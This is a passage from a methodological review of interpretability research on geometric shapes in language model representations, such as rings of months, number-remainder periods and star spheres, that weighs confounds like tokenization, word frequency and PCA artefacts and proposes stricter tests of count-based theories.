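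The same effect can make a probe look more successful than it is. Fu and colleagues probed the activations of seven pretrained models at the last token of numbers up to 999,999. The probes recovered the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. Fu and colleagues call this a harder test than probing single-token numbers, because the last token does not identify the whole number. But it does contain the last digit, which determines all three remainders. The probes did no better than chance on the remainder after division by 7, which depends on all the digits.

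For the US states, the problem is name length. Gemma's first principal component was strongly active for names with two tokens, such as West Virginia, New York and North Dakota, and Karkada and colleagues left it out of their published maps. Name length is also loosely related to geography, since ten of the 48 contiguous states have two-word names and seven of those states are east of the Mississippi. On a map, the component could therefore look like a weak east-west wave.

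Leaving out the component is reasonable, but repeating the analysis with only one-token names would be a cleaner control. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) studied how word frequency affects the similarity between models, then repeated the analysis using only words that are a single token in every model and found consistent results.

### Sums that span several tokens

Tokenization can also change what a model learns during training. Fu and colleagues also trained transformers on nothing but addition, starting from random weights. They varied the length of the numbers, the tokenizer and the number base:

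| Addition problems | Tokens | Readable remainders |
|---|---|---|
| Up to nine digits | Three digits each | 2, 5 and 10 |
| Up to three digits | Whole numbers | None |
| Six digits | Three digits each | 2, 5 and 10 |
| Six digits | Mostly whole numbers | None |
| Six digits, base 15 | | 3, 5 and 15 |
| Six digits, base 16 | | None |

With nine-digit problems, two optimizers and two random seeds all led to the same Fourier peaks. With three-digit problems, the peaks depended on the optimizer and the seed. One model trained with AdamW learned to solve new problems after 1.5 to 2 billion tokens, but another that differed only in its seed never did.

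An example shows why splitting a sum creates remainder problems. In 347,812 + 205,439 = 553,251, the last tokens of the two numbers are 812 and 439. They add up to 1,251, but the last token of the answer can only be 251, the remainder after division by 1,000. The other 1,000 becomes a carry, so the first token of the answer is 347 + 205 + 1 = 553. In general, each token of the answer is

cᵢ = (aᵢ + bᵢ + γᵢ) mod 1000

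where aᵢ and bᵢ are the matching tokens of the two numbers and γᵢ is the carry, either 0 or 1. In the three-digit problems, no sum exceeds 999, so the model never has to calculate a remainder.

Waves suit such problems because a wave that completes a whole number of oscillations between 0 and 1,000 has the same value at 1,251 and 251. But this is as true of seven oscillations as of a hundred, which give a period of 10, so it does not explain why period 10 stands out.

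Fu and colleagues argue that the task requires a large Φ₁₀₀₀, the total power at period 1,000 and its overtones, and that this leads to power at every period that divides 1,000. The second claim is weak because, with 1,000 numbers, each number is its own residue class modulo 1,000, so Φ₁₀₀₀ only measures how far apart the vectors are overall. It can be large in any embedding that distinguishes the numbers, even one with no power at period 10.

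A more likely reason is that the last digit of the answer depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. A model that learns this rule reduces 1,000 possible answers to 100. The rule also needs only ten points on a circle, 36 degrees apart, whereas a circle with period 1,000 would have points 0.36 degrees apart. This is an inference that the experiments do not test.

The six-digit comparison keeps the problems the same and changes only the tokenizer, which makes it the most direct evidence that tokenization matters. But a tokenizer with whole six-digit numbers needs up to a million number tokens instead of a thousand. Each token therefore appears far less often in training, which could also prevent the model from learning the pattern.

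These experiments also show a limit of predictions from word pairs, because a model can develop the familiar periods from text whose pair counts would not predict them. Suppose the last three digits of both numbers are random. Then the last token of the answer is equally likely to be any of the 1,000 possibilities, whatever the last token of the first number is. Every pair of last tokens occurs together as often as chance predicts, so M* contains no pattern for them. Only groups of three tokens, the two being added and their sum, contain the information.

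### Does the number base have to split into factors?

Fu and colleagues explain the role of the number base with the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, knowing the last digit of a number in base 10 is equivalent to knowing its remainders after division by 2 and by 5. For example, 7 is odd and leaves remainder 2 when divided by 5, while 8 is even and leaves remainder 3. Their sum is odd and divisible by 5, so its last digit must be 5.

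Base 15 splits in the same way into 3 and 5. But 16 is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, so all its factors greater than 1 share the divisor 2, and the problem does not split into independent parts. According to Fu and colleagues, training then puts too little pressure on the model to learn smaller remainders.

The theorem is correct but does not explain the result for base 16. In base 16, as in base 10, whether a sum is odd or even depends only on whether the two numbers are odd or even. Learning this would halve the number of possible last digits, so it would help the model predict the sum.

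The nine-digit experiment also conflicts with the argument. Each token of its answers is a remainder after division by 1,000, which is 8 times 125. Since 8 is a power of 2, like 16, the training signal should, by the argument, have been too weak for the model to learn whether a number is odd or even. Yet this could be read from the model almost perfectly. Small networks trained on addition modulo 113 also arrange their numbers in circles, although 113 is prime.

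Models trained on ordinary text can also learn remainders for division by powers of 2. In DeepSeek-V3, kappa was 98.4% for division by 4 and 95.4% for division by 8.

The change in periods from 2, 5 and 10 to 3, 5 and 15 is good evidence that the number base determines them in arithmetic training. The failure in base 16 remains unexplained, and it would help to know whether that model learned to add at all. Other bases could test the argument. If it is right, remainders on division by 3 and 4 should be readable in base 12, and none should be readable in base 9. Readable remainders on division by 3 in base 9 would therefore count against it.

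### A frequency direction can look like a number line

Word frequency can affect a measured shape in three ways:

- **A frequency direction.** The vectors may vary along one direction according to how common each word is.
- **Noise in rare words.** A rare word has few co-occurrences, so chance has a large effect on its counts.
- **Real differences in co-occurrence.** Some words have unusual neighbours, such as the years of the two world wars, and more text would not change this.

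Researchers have found directions that track word frequency in many kinds of word vectors. *All-but-the-Top* (2017) reports that the top two principal components encode frequency to a significant degree. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) found that a single direction in GPT-2 small's output embeddings correlates well with word frequency. *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation* (2026) analysed four texts with GloVe vectors and found that the first component had the same two poles in all four. In *War and Peace*, these poles were rare names such as "Gerasim" and common words such as "than".

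Word frequency is unlikely to cause the ring of months. Each month's name appears between 2,771 and 3,650 times in text8, excluding most uses of "may" as a verb, so there is little variation in frequency to represent.

For numbers, the risk is much greater. If the count of the number N is proportional to N^α, then

log count = α × log N + constant

A direction that stores log frequency would therefore also be a logarithmic number line. If α is −2, roughly the value Pajot and colleagues found in books, the numbers 1, 10 and 100 would lie at 0, −2 and −4 on a base-10 logarithmic scale. The numbers would be in order and evenly spaced even if the model had learned nothing about their size.

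Several studies have found such compressed number lines. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) compares them to the logarithmic number line that psychologists have proposed for humans. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) also finds that logarithmic or power-law curves capture most of the structure.

Awad, Elshehaby and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Numerical Frequency and Number-Line in Language Models*, tested whether this compression is related to the training text. They counted the whole numbers from 0 to 10,000 in four training corpora and estimated α for each corpus. They then projected the activations for numbers in nine base models trained on these corpora onto one dimension and estimated how compressed each model's line was. Models trained on corpora where large numbers were less rare had less compressed lines. Models with less compressed lines were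 also better at identifying the larger of two numbers.

Awad and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational. It covers nine models, but the four corpora provide only four values of α. Even a perfect ordering of four corpora would occur by chance one time in 24. The range up to 10,000 also includes numbers that many tokenizers split, so tokenization could contribute to the shape of the line.

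Round numbers could help separate frequency from size. In the British National Corpus, 100 occurs about 17 times as often as 99. With α = −2, that is the frequency expected of a number around 24. The number 100 should therefore lie near 24 if the line mainly represents frequency, and between 99 and 101 if it represents size.

### Removing the frequency direction

*Dialectograms* (2023) gives a method for removing frequency from word vectors. The method multiplies each word's vector by the logarithm of the word's frequency, adds up the results, and scales the sum to length 1. This gives the direction w that varies most with frequency. The method then subtracts from each vector its component along w.

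This method suits the months because their order in the calendar has little to do with their frequency. For numbers, it would also remove much of the genuine number line, because a number's size and frequency are closely related. Raunak and Gupta (2019), in *On Dimensional Linguistic Properties of the Word Embedding Space*, found that a related method, removing the top principal components, made word vectors worse for sentence classification and translation. So a shape that disappears after such a step may not have been an artefact.

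Nobody appears to have removed the frequency direction and then remeasured a ring, an open curve or a number spectrum. The closest test is the resampling experiment by Fu and colleagues, which kept the frequencies and removed everything else. Another useful control would be a permutation null that swaps labels only between words of similar frequency. This would measure how much of the agreement could come from frequency alone, without changing the vectors.

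### Rare words and rare facts

M* corrects for how common a word is but not for how uncertain its counts are. Suppose two unrelated words each occur 100 times in the 17 million words of text8. The number of times they are expected to appear within 16 words of each other by chance is about 0.02. The actual count is almost always zero, which gives an entry of −2. If they appear together once, the count is 53 times the expected value and the entry jumps to 1.93. But for two month names that occur 3,000 times each, the count expected by chance is about 17, with a typical random variation of about 4.

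Adding a small constant to every count avoids the extreme entries but can make the results depend on word frequency again. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* added 0.25 to each count for its star guides. If two stars each occur 20 times in the 131,000 words, they should appear within 30 words of each other 0.18 times by chance. A pair that never appears together is then counted as 0.25, which is above chance. Using only the 39 objects with enough mentions reduces this problem.

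Resampling the corpus helps distinguish real differences from noise. For the months, the same paper cut text8 into 40 segments, then 300 times drew 40 segments at random with replacement and recalculated the eigenvalues. A difference that appears in nearly every resample is probably a real feature of the text.

Common words can have noisier activations than rare ones. *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* (2026) measured how much the activations for 26 numbers varied in three models. The more frequent numbers varied more, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.85. The paper suggests this is because common numbers appear in more varied contexts. But the common numbers were also mostly small, so the correlation alone cannot show whether frequency or size is responsible.

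A pair of words may also need to appear together many times in the training data before a model represents their relation linearly. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied 24 factual relations, such as the one between musicians and their instruments. For each relation, they built a linear map from the activation of the subject (such as "Miles Davis") to the activation that produces the answer ("trumpet"). They then used the map to edit the subject's activation and measured how often the model gave a different answer that they had chosen, such as "guitar".

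This score correlated at 0.82 with how often subject and answer occurred together in the training data, but only at 0.66 with the frequency of the subject and 0.59 with that of the answer. Average scores exceeded 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had occurred together about 1,000 times on average for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, relations that reached these counts early in training already had good linear maps at that point.

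A pair that occurs 20 times and one that occurs 20,000 times can have the same entry in M*, so a prediction from M* should come with the raw counts. However, Merullo and colleagues studied maps between subjects and answers, and nobody has measured similar frequency thresholds for rings or curves. They also did not change the training data, so frequent relations may differ from rare ones in other ways.

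Stars and their constellations are an exception to the close link between accuracy and linear maps. A star and its constellation occurred together only about 21 times on average, and the linear map scored 44%. OLMo-7B still named the right constellation 84% of the time, so a model can answer correctly without representing the fact in this simple form.

### The month of May

In text8, "may" occurs 19,115 times, about six times as often as any other month, because it is usually a verb. When a word has several meanings, its co-occurrence relative to chance is the average over those meanings, weighted by how common each one is. Suppose May the month occurs near June three times as often as chance predicts, while the verb occurs near June exactly as often as chance. If 16% of the uses refer to the month, the average is

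0.16 × 3 + 0.84 × 1 = 1.32

The entry of M* falls from 1 to 0.28. The entries for the other months near May in the calendar also fall, so the vector for "may" no longer lies on the ring.

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* tries to count "may" only where it refers to the month. It counts the word if the next two words are digits, the previous word is a digit, or a neighbouring word is another month. This leaves 3,129 uses, similar to the counts for the other months, and raises the mean cosine between prediction and measurement from 0.90 to 0.96.

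The rule about neighbouring months is a weakness because it selects uses of "may" by the same co-occurrence that the researchers want to measure. It keeps "April, May and June", because "April" comes directly before "May", but drops "in May the river floods". Repeating the calculation with only the two rules about digits would show whether this selection affects the result.

Karkada and colleagues instead left May out when they computed the principal components of their word vectors. They also left it out after deleting the counts for pairs of months from the full table, but kept it in the small table with ten seasonal words.

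Results from Gemma 2 2B test this explanation directly. When the prompt was only the name of a month, May lay off the ring in every layer, but when it was "The month of the year is May", the distortion faded from layer to layer. The model and the word were the same, so the context must have made the difference. Static word vectors cannot adapt to context, which supports leaving May out of the analysis of those vectors.

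### When it is fair to leave something out

The case for excluding May is strong because a dictionary and the word counts show, without reference to the ring, that "may" is mostly a verb. The same test has to apply to every month. "March" and "august" also have other meanings in lower-case text, but their counts in text8 are similar to those of the other months, so there is less reason to exclude them.

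Researchers should also report the result with and without the exclusion. The months match the prediction well either way, with cosines of 0.90 and 0.96. The first component for the US states is a harder case, because Karkada and colleagues found its link to name length by examining the model's representations. Their reason is plausible, but deciding in advance to use only one-token names would leave less room for choice.

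Cleaning the text before counting can make some exclusions unnecessary. Karkada and colleagues removed all numerals with commas, so "1,800 people" is not counted as the year 1800, although "1800 people" still is.

Dropping words merely because they do not fit the predicted shape would be unfair. The years of the world wars, for example, have only one relevant meaning, and their unusual counts reflect what people write about. Karkada and colleagues kept these years and their kinks in the plots.

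## What counts as confirmation

Principal component analysis finds sines and cosines in almost any data with a smooth order, including data that have nothing to do with text. A ring of months in a language model is therefore weaker evidence than it seems for a theory that predicts a ring.

The reason is easiest to see for items on a line. The first principal component is the pattern with the most variation. If neighbouring items are alike, this pattern changes gradually along the line, so it typically rises from one end to the other. The second component must be at right angles to the first, so it reverses direction once, and the third reverses twice. These patterns are close to half a wave, a whole wave and one and a half waves. Plotting the first against the second gives a horseshoe.

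### Waves without text

Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in Multidimensional Scaling and Local Kernel Methods*, found such horseshoes in the voting records of the US House of Representatives. They explained the horseshoes with a model in which the similarity of two politicians falls exponentially with the distance between their political positions. An exponential kernel also fits the Wikipedia counts of years, so the two theories predict the same kind of curve.

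*Interpreting Principal Component Analyses of Spatial Population Genetic Variation* (Novembre and Stephens, 2008) showed that waves generally appear on maps of the principal components of genetic variation when nearby populations are more alike than distant ones, without requiring any particular migration. Researchers had interpreted similar waves and gradients on maps of human genetic variation as traces of ancient migrations. The slow waves over the map of US states have the same form.

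Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) proved in *PCA of High Dimensional Random Walks with Comparison to Neural Network Training* that even a random walk can produce these curves. Suppose each step has length 1 and a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. The steps are then almost at right angles to one another. The positions after 30 and 50 steps share only the first 30 steps, so their inner product is about 30. In general, the Gram matrix entry for the positions after i and j steps is about the smaller of i and j.

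After centring, the eigenvectors of this table are cosine waves. The nth wave completes n/2 oscillations over the walk and accounts for 6/(π²n²) of the variance. Plotting any two components against each other gives a Lissajous curve, although nothing in the walk oscillates.

Shinn (2023), in *Phantom Oscillations in Principal Component Analysis*, identified two common properties of data that produce such waves: smoothness, and patterns that recur with a shift in time or space. The hidden-season model of the months has both, because each word's frequency follows the same smooth peak, shifted to a different date. The overtone with two oscillations a year therefore does not mean that any word peaks twice a year.

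A ring or a Lissajous curve shows that similarity falls with distance, but not that counts in the training text caused it. Practice at calculating with months, for example, could also be the cause. Karkada and colleagues cite Park and colleagues (2025), who found that such shapes can form within a single prompt if the prompt is a random walk over a grid of words. In that case, the arrangement comes from the prompt, not the training text.

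### What smoothness does not predict

The count-based theory also predicts quantities that differ between smooth data sets. The next table compares a random walk with the earlier example, an exponential kernel of width s = 0.5 on an open line.

| Component | Random walk: oscillations | Random walk: share of variance | Exponential kernel: oscillations | Exponential kernel: share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
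| First | 0.5 | 61% | 0.73 | 35% |
| Second | 1 | 15% | 1.11 | 20% |
| Third | 1.5 | 7% | 1.62 | 11% |

The kernel and the random walk both give a horseshoe, but with different proportions. As the kernel gets wider, its values approach those of the random walk, so comparing the two is only informative if the kernel is fairly narrow.

For the months of the year, the corresponding comparison is a random walk that returns to its starting point. The walk's ring is exactly twice as wide as its first overtone. In the word vectors computed from text8, the months' ring is about 1.5 times as wide as the first overtone. This difference is too small to judge from a plot, and Karkada and colleagues did not report the ratio for Gemma 2 2B.

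The cosine between predicted and measured vectors is also a poor test of amplitudes. Suppose the true ratio is 1.5 and everything else is ideal. A prediction from the closed random walk, with a ratio of 2, would still reach a cosine of

(1.5 × 2 + 1 × 1) / (√(1.5² + 1²) × √(2² + 1²)) = 0.99

The score of 0.96 for the months in text8 is therefore good evidence for the ring and its overtone, but almost none for their relative sizes. Researchers should report the amplitudes separately.

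The counts also predict specific places where the symmetry fails, such as kinks in the curve for years at the two world wars, which we would not expect from smoothness alone. So far, Karkada and colleagues have shown these kinks only in vectors computed from the same counts. It would be more convincing to find them in a language model, and to find smaller ones in a model trained on text with fewer articles about the wars.

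A more general version of this test would subtract from the month table the part that distance explains, do the same for a model's Gram matrix, and correlate the remainders. If the remainders matched, a general fall of similarity with distance could not explain the match. With only 66 pairs of months the result would be noisy, but the years from 1700 to 2020 give more than 50,000 pairs. Neither Karkada and colleagues nor *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* reports such a comparison.

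Both the theory and the view that counts are irrelevant predict that the ring survives the deletion of every pair of months, so its survival doesn't favor either one. The contrast between helper words is more informative, because seasonal words restored the order of the months and number words did not. For word vectors, this contrast confirms which counts matter. It cannot show that counts matter in a language model, because word vectors get all their information from counts.

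### A ladder of tests

The tests in the next table run roughly from the easiest to pass to the hardest.

| Test | What passing it excludes |
|---|---|
| Correct order | A random arrangement, or one that follows word length or frequency |
| Agreement above a permutation null | A match that comes only from rotating the prediction to fit |
| Amplitudes from a kernel fitted on counts alone | Most other kernels that fall with distance |
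| Success on held-out text or concepts | Quirks of one text, or choices that suit one concept |
| Correct prediction of no curve | A theory that would predict a curve for anything |
| Retraining on altered text | Causes that the alteration left in place |

Finding the months in calendar order around a ring is enough to rule out coincidence, because twelve months can be arranged on a ring in about 20 million ways, ignoring the starting point and direction. Seven weekdays can be arranged in only 360 ways, so finding them in order is weaker evidence.

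Shuffling the labels for a permutation null destroys the smoothness of the data along with the order, so any theory in which neighbours are alike will beat it. A stricter null would keep the order and replace the measured kernel with many arbitrary kernels that also fall with distance. If most of them match the model as well as the measured kernel does, the counts add nothing beyond the order.

Held-out data have a similar limitation. Both halves of the data are equally smooth, so ordinary cross-validation does not detect phantom oscillations, as Shinn found. When the symmetry fitted to some Bach chorales predicts the chord vectors of others, the pattern is not an accident of the chosen pieces, but another theory of smooth similarity might pass the same test. Comparison with the rival symmetries is more informative, because they also impose regular structure on the chords and most of them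 fit worse.

The measurement method can also favour smooth curves. Modell fitted the curve for release dates on half of 29,503 songs, films and books and tested it on the other half. The probe penalizes sharp bends. A straight line has no penalty and a slow wave has a small one, so the probe tends to produce these patterns when the data do not clearly support others. Modell set the strength of the penalty from the data, which should limit this effect.

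In a further experiment, Modell moved activations along the curve, which changed the release years that Llama 2-7b gave. This is evidence that the model uses the curve, but not that the curve comes from counts.

Predicting where curves should be absent is a harder test of the theory than predicting where they should appear. The best candidates are concepts with a known order whose co-occurrence counts do not fall with distance. Stars are already such a case in text8, so the theory would predict no sphere for models trained on similar text. Most of the tested models do have one, so the theory depends on the untested assumption that their training data include enough text about stargazing.

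Retraining is the only one of these tests that changes the supposed cause in a language model. Fu and colleagues did this for representations of numbers. For word vectors, Karkada and colleagues cite an experiment by Chiang and colleagues (2020), who found that analogies still worked after they removed every training sentence that contained both words of an analogy's word pair, such as "king" and "queen".

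A similar experiment for months could replace every month name in the training text with a randomly chosen one. All months would then have the same neighbouring words, and the ring should disappear. But any theory in which a model learns the calendar from text predicts this, including theories that don't involve pair counts.

A better experiment would change the kernel and keep the order. Suppose each month name stays the same half the time and otherwise changes to one of its two neighbours in the calendar, each with a probability of one quarter. This blurs the counts. It multiplies the amplitude of a wave with n oscillations a year by about

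1/2 + 1/2 × cos(30° × n)

The factor is 0.93 for the ring and 0.75 for the first overtone. If the ring was 1.5 times as wide as its overtone, that ratio should rise to almost 1.9. This calculation assumes that entries of M* are small enough to be proportional to the excess over chance. The predicted ratio can't be derived from smoothness alone. The retraining by Fu and colleagues shows that such an experiment is feasible.

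### Counts from one text, models from another

Karkada and colleagues computed their predictions from Wikipedia and compared them with Gemma 2 2B, whose training text includes much besides Wikipedia. The kernel in that text could be wider or narrower than in Wikipedia.

This matters more for the amplitudes than for the order. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* points out that corpora with the same symmetry can have very different eigenvalues. In a milder case, the eigenvalues drifted when the researchers varied the window for counting chords, while the angles between neighbouring chords stayed mostly the same. The circle of fifths also appeared in earlier chord vectors from about 89,000 popular songs, a very different source from Bach.

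If the amplitudes predicted from Wikipedia do not fit Gemma, it is unclear whether the theory is wrong or Wikipedia was the wrong corpus to use. A good fit could also be partly luck. But agreement on the order and general shape is more impressive because much of Gemma's training text was not used to make the prediction.

The obvious remedy is to count word pairs in the model's own training text. Merullo and colleagues have already done this for the OLMo models in their study of factual relations. Researchers could also train smaller models for this purpose, since they would then know every token in the training data.

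### A model's Gram matrix in place of counts

The studies of chords and stars did not use counts to make the predictions they tested on trained models. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* used the Gram matrix of the model's own activations in place of M*.

For ChordBERT, the procedure had three steps:

1. Compute the Gram matrix of the 24 average chord activations.
2. Average the entries that should be equal if transposition and inversion leave the table unchanged.
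3. Compute vectors from these averages and compare them with the original activations.

If the Gram matrix has the symmetry exactly, the match is perfect, whatever text or music the model was trained on. The cosine of 0.91 therefore measures how symmetric ChordBERT's representations are. This is a finding about the model, since its activations need not have this symmetry, but it does not show that counts predict the symmetry.

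The offset between the circles of major and minor chords depends on the corpus, so the researchers could calculate it from counts in the chorales and test it against the offset in ChordBERT. They do not report this comparison, which would be most informative with counts from ChordBERT's own training data.

The first test on the stars measured how much of each model's Gram matrix depends only on the angle between two objects. The pairs were sorted into 10-degree bins, and each entry was replaced with the average of its bin. In Mistral Large 2, the bin averages explained 49% of the variation, compared with 0.2% after shuffling the objects. The share ranged from 7% in gpt-oss-120b to 58% in Qwen3-235B. Even there, about two fifths of the variation depends on something else, such as whether an object is a star or a constellation.

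The researchers then looked for the sphere in the first four components of Mistral Large 2 and chose the three-dimensional part that fitted best. They repeated this search for every shuffle, so the choice does not explain the high score. They also fitted the sphere's overall size. The sky positions came from astronomy, so this comparison did not use counts either.

One result does connect counts with a language model. As a function of angle, the kernel from the four star guides correlated at 0.95 with the kernel from Mistral Large 2's Gram matrix. But the selection of the guides favoured counts that fall with angle, as the model's similarities do, and two falling curves usually correlate highly. The correlation was 0.18 for text8, which was not selected that way.

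### How pair counts could reach deeper layers

The proofs are about static word vectors, but most of the shapes found in language models are in activations several layers deep. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* offers a partial explanation of why pair counts could still matter in those layers.

In a transformer, tokens exchange information through attention. Each layer has several attention heads. A head gives every earlier token in the context a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and adds a weighted sum of vectors computed from those tokens to the current activation. The weights depend on the context, but one can average them over a large text. Let P(s, t) be the average weight that token s gives to token t. If t occurs at most once in each context, then

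P(s, t) = (average weight when t is present) × (probability that t is present)

The second of the paper's two factors is a form of co-occurrence. As an invented example, suppose "snow" appears before "January" in 4% of contexts and before "July" in 1%, and receives a weight of 0.02 when it appears. Its average weights are then 0.0008 and 0.0002, so "snow" contributes four times as much to the average activation for "January" as to the one for "July". A word like "the" contributes about equally to every month, and centring removes such shared contributions. Months that occur with similar words therefore receive similar additions in each layer.

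To test how far averages go, the researchers predicted the average activation of each of the 1,000 most frequent tokens in every layer. They started from the static embeddings and applied the model's own weights, but replaced the attention in each context with the average attention P. They also tried a version in which each token's total attention to these 1,000 tokens stayed the same but was split in proportion to co-occurrence within five words. The scores are cosines between predicted and measured averages after centring, averaged over layers:

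| Source of the attention weights | GPT-2 | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Measured average attention | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Co-occurrence within five words | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| None: each token processed alone | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Average attention of a different token | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Average attention works well, and co-occurrence comes closest to it among the alternatives. But the model's embeddings and weights already give a high score when each token is alone. Co-occurrence closes only about a third of the gap between that score and average attention's score in GPT-2, and about a quarter in Gemma 2 2B. In Qwen3-14B, the co-occurrence version became numerically unstable, so we can learn little from its low score.

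This also does not directly test predictions from M*. The co-occurrence version uses raw counts, which common words dominate, and takes everything except the division of attention from the trained model. The scores cover 1,000 frequent tokens together, so they do not show how accurately this version would reproduce the ring of months. The *Attention Mean Fields* paper reports a strong correlation between average attention and co-occurrence, but argues that co-occurrence alone cannot explain how representations change from layer to layer.

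The link is closest early in training. In Pythia models with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters, the researchers again replaced the output of every attention head, this time using the tokens actually present in each context, weighted by average attention and ignoring word order. For about the first 100 training steps, this barely changed the models' predictions, even though the predictions were improving quickly. At that stage, a head's attention to different tokens varied by a factor of only about 1.5, so its output depended mostly on which words were present.

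From step 128, after roughly 270 million tokens, the models began to depend on more than these averages. By the end of training, attention varied by a factor of more than 20. Karkada and colleagues cite other studies in which networks learn simple correlations between tokens before more complex ones. If pair counts create the ring of months, one might expect to find it in early Pythia checkpoints. Finding it only much later would suggest a different cause.

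Average activations also account for less of what a model represents in later layers. On a measure that weights all dimensions equally, token identity explained about 90% of the variation in GPT-2's activations at the input and about 25% by the last layer. In Gemma 2 2B, it fell from 85% to about 15%. Karkada and colleagues avoided most of the variation that token identity doesn't explain by using prompts that differed only in the month or year. Their comparison therefore tests the part of the representation where a theory of static vectors is most likely to be right.

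### Six concepts on the ladder

In the table below, "word vectors" are vectors computed from counts, and "by eye" means that the researchers compared plots without computing a score. For number periods, the prediction comes from how often each number occurs. "Correct order" then means the correct periods, and "no curve" means that remainders should be unreadable when every number in the text is random.

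| Concept | Correct order | Above a permutation null | Amplitudes from counts | Held-out text or concepts | No curve | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | Word vectors and Gemma 2 2B | Word vectors | Word vectors, by eye | Gemma 2 2B, by eye | Word vectors with number words as helpers | Not tested |
| Years | Word vectors and Gemma 2 2B | Not tested | Word vectors, by eye | Gemma 2 2B, by eye | Not tested | Not tested |
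| Places | By eye, with a prediction from a map | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Chords | Word vectors and ChordBERT | Word vectors; ChordBERT from its own Gram matrix | No separate score | Word vectors from other chorales | Not tested | Not tested |
| Stars | Selected star guides and most of seven models | Selected star guides; Mistral Large 2 without counts | No separate score | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
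| Number periods | Many models | Not tested | Not tested | Many models | Passed in a retrained transformer | Peaks remained with frequency alone |
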